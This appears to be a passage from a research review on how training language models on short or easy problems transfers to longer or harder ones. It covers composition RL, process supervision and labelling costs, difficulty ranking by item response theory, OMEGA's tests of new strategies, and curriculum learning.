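Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, found similar gains in larger models. They suggest that linking two easy problems helps because it makes a harder one that the model can learn from again, which has little to do with length. Their reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt is right. When they trained a four-billion-parameter model on 12,000 problems, it was soon solving about 75% of them on every attempt.

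Training worked better when the paired problems were linked. With the same number of training examples, the average score over six benchmarks was 30.3% after training on linked pairs, 28.1% after training on single problems, and 24.8% after training on unlinked pairs in one prompt. When the prompt included the first answer, the score was 28.0%, so the model seems to benefit from having to work out that answer and use it.

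The largest gain that Xu and colleagues report is probably misleading. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 22 points higher on AIME 2024 after training on linked pairs than after training on single problems. But after training on single problems, it scored well below a 14-billion-parameter model, so the baseline was unusually weak. The three smaller models gained between three and nine points.

Models generally need some practice at combining steps, even if they can do each step separately. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on single operations led to 14.8% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 42.6% after training on chains. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen two-part chains. If it hadn't, it didn't learn to handle the longer chains.

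A task's difficulty depends on how its steps fit together as well as on how many there are. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to use more numbers than they had practised with. But they mastered solutions that divide evenly into smaller calculations before ones in which each calculation is nested inside another, even when the number of operations was the same. Park and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with handling longer inputs.

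### From office work to software

Real projects aren't neat chains of solved problems, but training on one kind of long task may still help with another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web searches. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

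After training, the model also ran formal tests in 73% of its programming attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. Ritchie and colleagues think it had become better at choosing its next goal, keeping track of what it had found, remembering the original requirements and checking its work. For example, before training, it noted that a student's timetable could include only second-year courses, but then added a first-year course while fixing an overloaded semester. After training, it followed the rule.

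The study doesn't isolate the cause. Ritchie and colleagues didn't compare the long office tasks with short ones, or with an equal amount of programming practice, and they trained only one model once. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learned from 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have copied useful habits such as running tests.

The improvement was also uneven. The trained model solved 77 programming tasks that the original had failed, but the net gain was only about 42 of the 731 tasks, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

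### Labelling a long chain step by step

Linked mathematics problems are easy to supervise. If the answers to the short problems are known, a program can work out the answer to the whole chain, and no person has to read the model's reasoning. In the runs that Xu and colleagues examined, the model almost never reached the right final answer after getting the first one wrong (0.43% of cases). Rewarding the right final answer was therefore a fairly reliable way to reward the step before it as well.

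Most long jobs have no answer key, so someone must judge the work itself. Process supervision means giving feedback on each step as well as on the result. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) traces this approach to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. In principle, a person who can judge each step can label a chain of any length.

A step after a mistake can follow logically from a wrong number, so someone has to decide whether to count it as correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole sequence up to each step, so everything from the first error onwards counts as wrong.

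Judging steps separately works only if each mistake is visible in a single step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) tested an automatic check on 50 solutions to school mathematics problems. Six solutions had a wrong final answer even though the check had passed every step. The check verified the calculations but didn't detect when a solution had set up the problem wrongly.

In an office-work example from Ritchie and colleagues, an agent reviewing a company's software contracts converts every price to a monthly cost. This makes the prices easier to compare but hides the fact that one annual contract renews automatically next week. A supervisor who looked only at the conversion would find nothing wrong with it. *GPRM* (2026) therefore trains a model to judge each step against the original problem and the steps before and after it. A human supervisor who works this way has to understand more of the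 task than one who checks each step separately.

People also find it hard to say exactly where a long argument goes wrong. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of physicists reading AI-written solutions agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first wrong step. They agreed to within one step 64% of the time.

The work is also slow. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling solutions to advanced mathematics problems step by step for *Hard2Verify* (2025). For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), people looked for the original mistake in long agent runs, typically taking 30 to 40 minutes per judgement. At that rate, the 1,343 judgements they submitted would have taken roughly 670 to 900 hours.

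A model can also learn to choose better individual steps and still finish fewer tasks. Nie and colleagues trained a model on a text-based simulator of school science experiments, using either short examples alone or examples of mixed lengths. The model trained on mixed lengths chose the same action as the reference solution 82% of the time, compared with 70% for short examples alone, but it completed only 27 of 90 runs, compared with 46. This may be because every step in the reference examples starts from a correct position, so the model gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

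## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

In much of the research on easy-to-hard transfer, the test problems are harder mainly because they are longer. A model may succeed on them by extending what it learned on short problems to long ones, which is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar idea. The R-HORIZON and h1 experiments at least separated length from difficulty by linking existing problems into longer ones.

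### When "harder" means "longer"

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes easy-to-hard generalisation as training on three-step plans and testing on five-step ones. Each problem lists the steps of a job such as mowing the lawn, how long each step takes, and which steps must wait for others. Some steps can run in parallel, so the model has to work out the shortest time for the whole job by finding the slowest chain of dependent steps and adding up their times. A larger plan has more chains to compare, but the method is the same.

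Training small Qwen models on the smaller plans improved their results on larger ones with every training method except training on answers without reasoning.

They also tested the effect of changing the notation without adding steps. They wrote the same kind of plan as a graph or as computer code, trained models on one of these forms, and tested them on plans in ordinary English. The models generally improved little or got worse. After training on graphs, one model just added up all the times in an English problem, as if no steps could overlap. Changing the notation was a bigger obstacle than adding steps, even though the method was the same.

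Making a problem slightly longer can also make its answer harder to find. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, then tested them with five numbers. A five-number answer needs only one more operation, but there are 56 times as many expressions to consider, counting every order of the numbers, choice of operations and placement of brackets. Models did much better with five numbers if they had been trained on worked reasoning and not just on answers, perhaps because they learned from the reasoning how to search.

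### Easy examples and hard questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking a question requires, the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how hard the question was for other models to learn. Three of these measure length in some way. Easy school mathematics problems had two or three steps, and hard ones had six to 11. The measures correlated only weakly with each other, so a question that was hard by one measure was often easy by another.

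For each measure, Hase and colleagues compared accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and with no training:

gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Suppose a model answers 50% of the hard questions with no training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on easy examples then gives 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones does. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the measured share was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones.

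The model received very little training, in some experiments only ten examples in the prompt. Ten third-grade science questions can't teach a model college physics, yet third-grade questions recovered 57% of the gap on college-level science and mathematics, compared with 74% for eighth-grade questions. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They also couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions before. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn an easy idea and extend it to a harder one.

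The study by Hase and colleagues is more useful as evidence about supervision. People make more mistakes when they label hard questions, and the study imitated this by adding wrong labels. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy examples gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard examples. But the researchers could test models only on questions that people can already answer reliably. They say the results may not hold for problems that nobody can label, such as open scientific questions.

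### Recognising a good answer

A model trained on easy problems may be able to recognise correct answers to harder problems even when it can't find them itself. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes a method based on this. The researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained an evaluator on human feedback about the steps in solutions to level 1 to 3 problems, then had it score candidate solutions to level 4 and 5 problems. A system can pick the highest-scoring candidate, or use the scores as rewards to train the model that writes the solutions.

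Picking the best of 1,024 candidates per problem from a 34-billion-parameter model gave 52.5% accuracy on MATH500. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the evaluator's scores reached 34.0%. MATH500 includes problems from all five difficulty levels, so these figures don't measure success on hard problems alone.

Recognising an idea can be easier than finding it because the reader has only one candidate to check. Someone who needs a substitution to solve an equation has many to choose from, while a reader of the solution can check whether the chosen one fits and whether the algebra follows. A model that rarely finds the necessary idea may still find it a few times in 1,024 attempts, and the evaluator only has to pick out one of those attempts.

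An evaluator trained on easy problems may be able to select correct solutions to hard ones by checking steps that resemble those in easier solutions. If so, it has learned to check familiar kinds of steps in new places, which is closer to transfer from short tasks to long ones. The new idea comes from the model's many attempts, and no evaluator can select it if the model never produces it.

The evaluator can also misjudge a solution, since wrong solutions to hard problems can be very convincing. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol mistook its own incomplete geometry arguments for proofs.

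### Ranking questions by what models get wrong

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that earlier studies were too optimistic, partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. They collected existing results from thousands of language models on six sets of questions and applied a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

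Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of answering the question correctly. Kordi and colleagues estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the results. They then sorted the questions in each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, trained a model on each group and tested it on the other nine.

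Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and it helped less as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was large, some models did worse than with no extra training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern varied between datasets, and on a set of school science questions training made almost no difference at any difficulty.

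These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because Kordi and colleagues compare trained models with untrained ones, while Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training. If hard examples raise accuracy by two points and easy ones by one and a half, the easy examples provide 75% of the gain from hard ones, even though neither helped much. Questions that people find hard are also often easy for models, so many of the hard questions in the earlier study may have been close in difficulty to the easy ones for a model. Hase and colleagues had also already seen the benefit fall when they trained on third-grade questions.

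Ranking questions by models' results still doesn't separate length from insight. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on school word problems but at −0.08 on competition problems from MATH. School problems need few ideas, so it makes sense that extra steps account for more of their difficulty. But the length of the answer correlated with difficulty at 0.56 on the MATH problems, so two measures of length can give different results. A question may be in the hardest group because it needs a long calculation, an obscure fact or a rare idea, or because its answer key is wrong.

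The training groups were also small, with only about 130 questions each for school word problems. Retraining a whole model on so few examples can damage it, which may be why some results fell below the untrained level. But such damage wouldn't explain why nearby groups did better than distant ones.

### Larger problems, combined methods and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, came much closer to separating the two kinds of difficulty. They wrote programs that generate mathematics problems from 40 templates, so they knew which method a problem required and could change its size without changing the method. They tested models on problems that differed from the training problems in one of these ways:

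- **Larger problems.** The model learns to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular eight-sided figure, and the test uses a 12-sided one.
- **Combined methods.** The model learns to find the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the highest common factor of two polynomials.
- **New strategies.** The model learns to count the words it can spell with a limited stock of letters by going through the cases. In the test, the words have n letters and there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The limit rules out only the three words that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

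Another new-strategy problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x = 4. In training, the model could solve equations by listing every fraction that might be a root and trying each one. No fraction works here, but replacing x with t − 2/t gives a quadratic equation in t⁵. The mathematician's eight-hour proof depended on the same kind of step.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems per experiment. The table lists some of the changes in accuracy on the test problems.

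| Test problems | A strong result | A weak result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, same method | +53 points on logic puzzles | No change on the largest common-factor problems |
| Two methods combined | +15 points | No change on common factors combined with polynomial roots |
| New strategy | +10 points | −30 points on the rank of a matrix |

In the logic puzzles, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Accuracy rose by 61 points on puzzles of the size the model had practised, and most of that gain carried over to larger ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on problems of the practised sizes but by only eight points on larger ones.

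Practice on easier problems did not always improve results on harder ones, even when a fixed procedure solves both. When a model practised finding highest common factors on all the smaller problem sizes, its accuracy on the largest stayed at 3%.

The model struggled to combine skills even when it had learned each one well. Training raised accuracy on one kind of polygon problem by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on most combinations of skills rose by only a few points or not at all. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the practised skills with a similar one.

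Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most of the seven sets. In the set that improved by ten points, the model still used the old method and succeeded only on simple versions where that method happened to work. In the set on matrix rank (the number of independent rows in a table of numbers), accuracy rose by 56 points on the familiar problems but fell from 70% to 40% on the ones designed for a different approach.

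The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model usually began below 20% on problems that needed a new strategy, compared with about 30% on the logic puzzles. The model also started very low on the largest common-factor problems and failed to improve, even though they needed no new idea. Low starting accuracy may therefore explain some of the difference, though it can't explain the drop on matrix rank. Training also rewarded the model only on problems where the old method worked, so it got no practice at noticing that a method had stopped working.

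Even on larger problems of a familiar type, mistakes in individual steps were only part of the difficulty. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers about matrix rank and found that calculation took up about 65% of its reasoning on the smallest problems but less than 40% on the largest. Guesses about the answer made up much of the difference. The large problems didn't require a new idea, and the calculations R1 did carry out were more reliable on them than on the small ones.

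### Which difficulties benefit from an easy start

In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied when it helps to train on easy problems before hard ones. They built 12 artificial tasks, such as reversing a sequence, completing a string of brackets and tracking who owns what after a series of exchanges. In 33 sets of problems, they varied one source of difficulty and kept the rest of the task fixed. Most of the models were small transformers trained from scratch.

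Unlike the models in OMEGA, these models eventually practised on the hardest problems too, so the study tests whether easy problems prepare a model to learn hard ones. On the hardest level, a schedule that moved from easy to hard beat its exact reverse in 92 of 99 comparisons, though both schedules included the same amount of practice at each level.

Shin and Alvarez-Melis also sorted the results by type of difficulty. They compared four schedules, of which two moved gradually from easy to hard, one moved from easy to hard more crudely, and one was a random mixture. The table shows how often one of the two gradual schedules performed best. If the schedule made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

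| Type of difficulty | Example | Best over all levels | Best on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length | A longer input sequence | 25 of 39 | 23 of 39 |
| Answer length | More missing brackets to fill in | 10 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Entity complexity | More types of bracket | 26 of 39 | 23 of 39 |
| Procedural complexity | More exchanges to track | 11 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

Gradual schedules did best when the problems had longer inputs or more kinds of item, and they were especially good for long answers at the hardest level. They did worst overall on procedural complexity. That category is also largely about length, since tracking five exchanges takes the same method as tracking two. None of the four categories isolates problems that need a new idea, so the results don't show whether an easy start helps less with ideas than with length.

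The counts are also less certain than they look, because some problem sets belong to more than one category and each set appears three times, once for each amount of training Shin and Alvarez-Melis tried.

In another experiment, a model trained first on one level of difficulty and then only on a harder one. Easier practice could help by giving the model a head start on the harder problems or by making it learn them faster. Across all pairs of levels, the head start equaled about 43% of the second stage of training, and the model then learned roughly twice as fast. When the second level was the hardest, the head start shrank to about 12%, but the model learned almost three times as fast.

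So easy training can leave a model much better prepared to learn hard problems, even if it does little to improve the model's immediate performance on them. Tests like OMEGA's would not measure this benefit because they give the model no practice on the new problems. If a supervisor can label even a few hard examples, easy training may be more useful than those tests suggest.

The order of training mattered much less for models that had already learned from large amounts of text. Shin and Alvarez-Melis trained three such models on science and general-knowledge questions, using difficulty labels from Hase and colleagues. The random mixture had the highest average accuracy for every model and amount of training. When they then gave small models increasing amounts of general practice on the artificial tasks, the advantage of easy-to-hard order over its reverse fell from 13.5 points to 2.3. This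 fits Hase and colleagues' explanation of their own results, since a model that already has the relevant skills has less to gain from easy examples.

### Two kinds of transfer or one

The matrix-rank result is the best evidence that short-to-long and easy-to-hard transfer are separate phenomena. The same training made the model much better at using a familiar method and much worse at problems that required a different one. This makes sense if practice mainly makes a model more likely to use the method it practised, which helps on longer problems that need the same method but hurts when that method no longer works. People showed part of the same pattern in the matchstick experiment.

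Alternatively, there may be only one kind of transfer, which gets weaker with distance from the training data. A slightly longer problem is close to what the model was trained on, a combination of two methods is further away, and a new strategy is usually furthest. This would explain the gradual decline that Kordi and colleagues found. It would also explain failures that involve no new idea, such as the planning models' inability to carry a method from graphs to English, or the h1 model's small improvement on chains longer than those it was trained on. What counts as an insight depends on the solver, so a strategy that looks new to a person may be close to something in a model's training data.

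Nobody has a good independent measure of distance, so this explanation can fit any failure if we assume that the problem was too far away. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues made a start by comparing the structure of each test plan with the most similar plans the model had learned to solve. Similarity predicted success, but the highest correlation was about 0.3, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. All their plans also needed the same method, so the measure hasn't been tested on problems that require a new method.

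There isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations. OMEGA is the only one of these studies that deliberately tests new strategies, and its training experiments used small models and started from very different levels of accuracy. Models with far more training might have already learned most of the strategies it tests. But the results do show that a model that can extend a method to larger problems won't necessarily find a different method when a problem requires one.

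A better experiment would begin with two sets of test problems on which a model has the same accuracy, say 30%. One set would be longer versions of the training problems, and the other would be the same length as the training problems but require a different idea. If training on the short, familiar problems raised accuracy equally on both sets, there would be little reason to distinguish two kinds of transfer. If it helped only with the longer problems, the researchers could then tell the model the missing idea to check whether it could carry out the new method.
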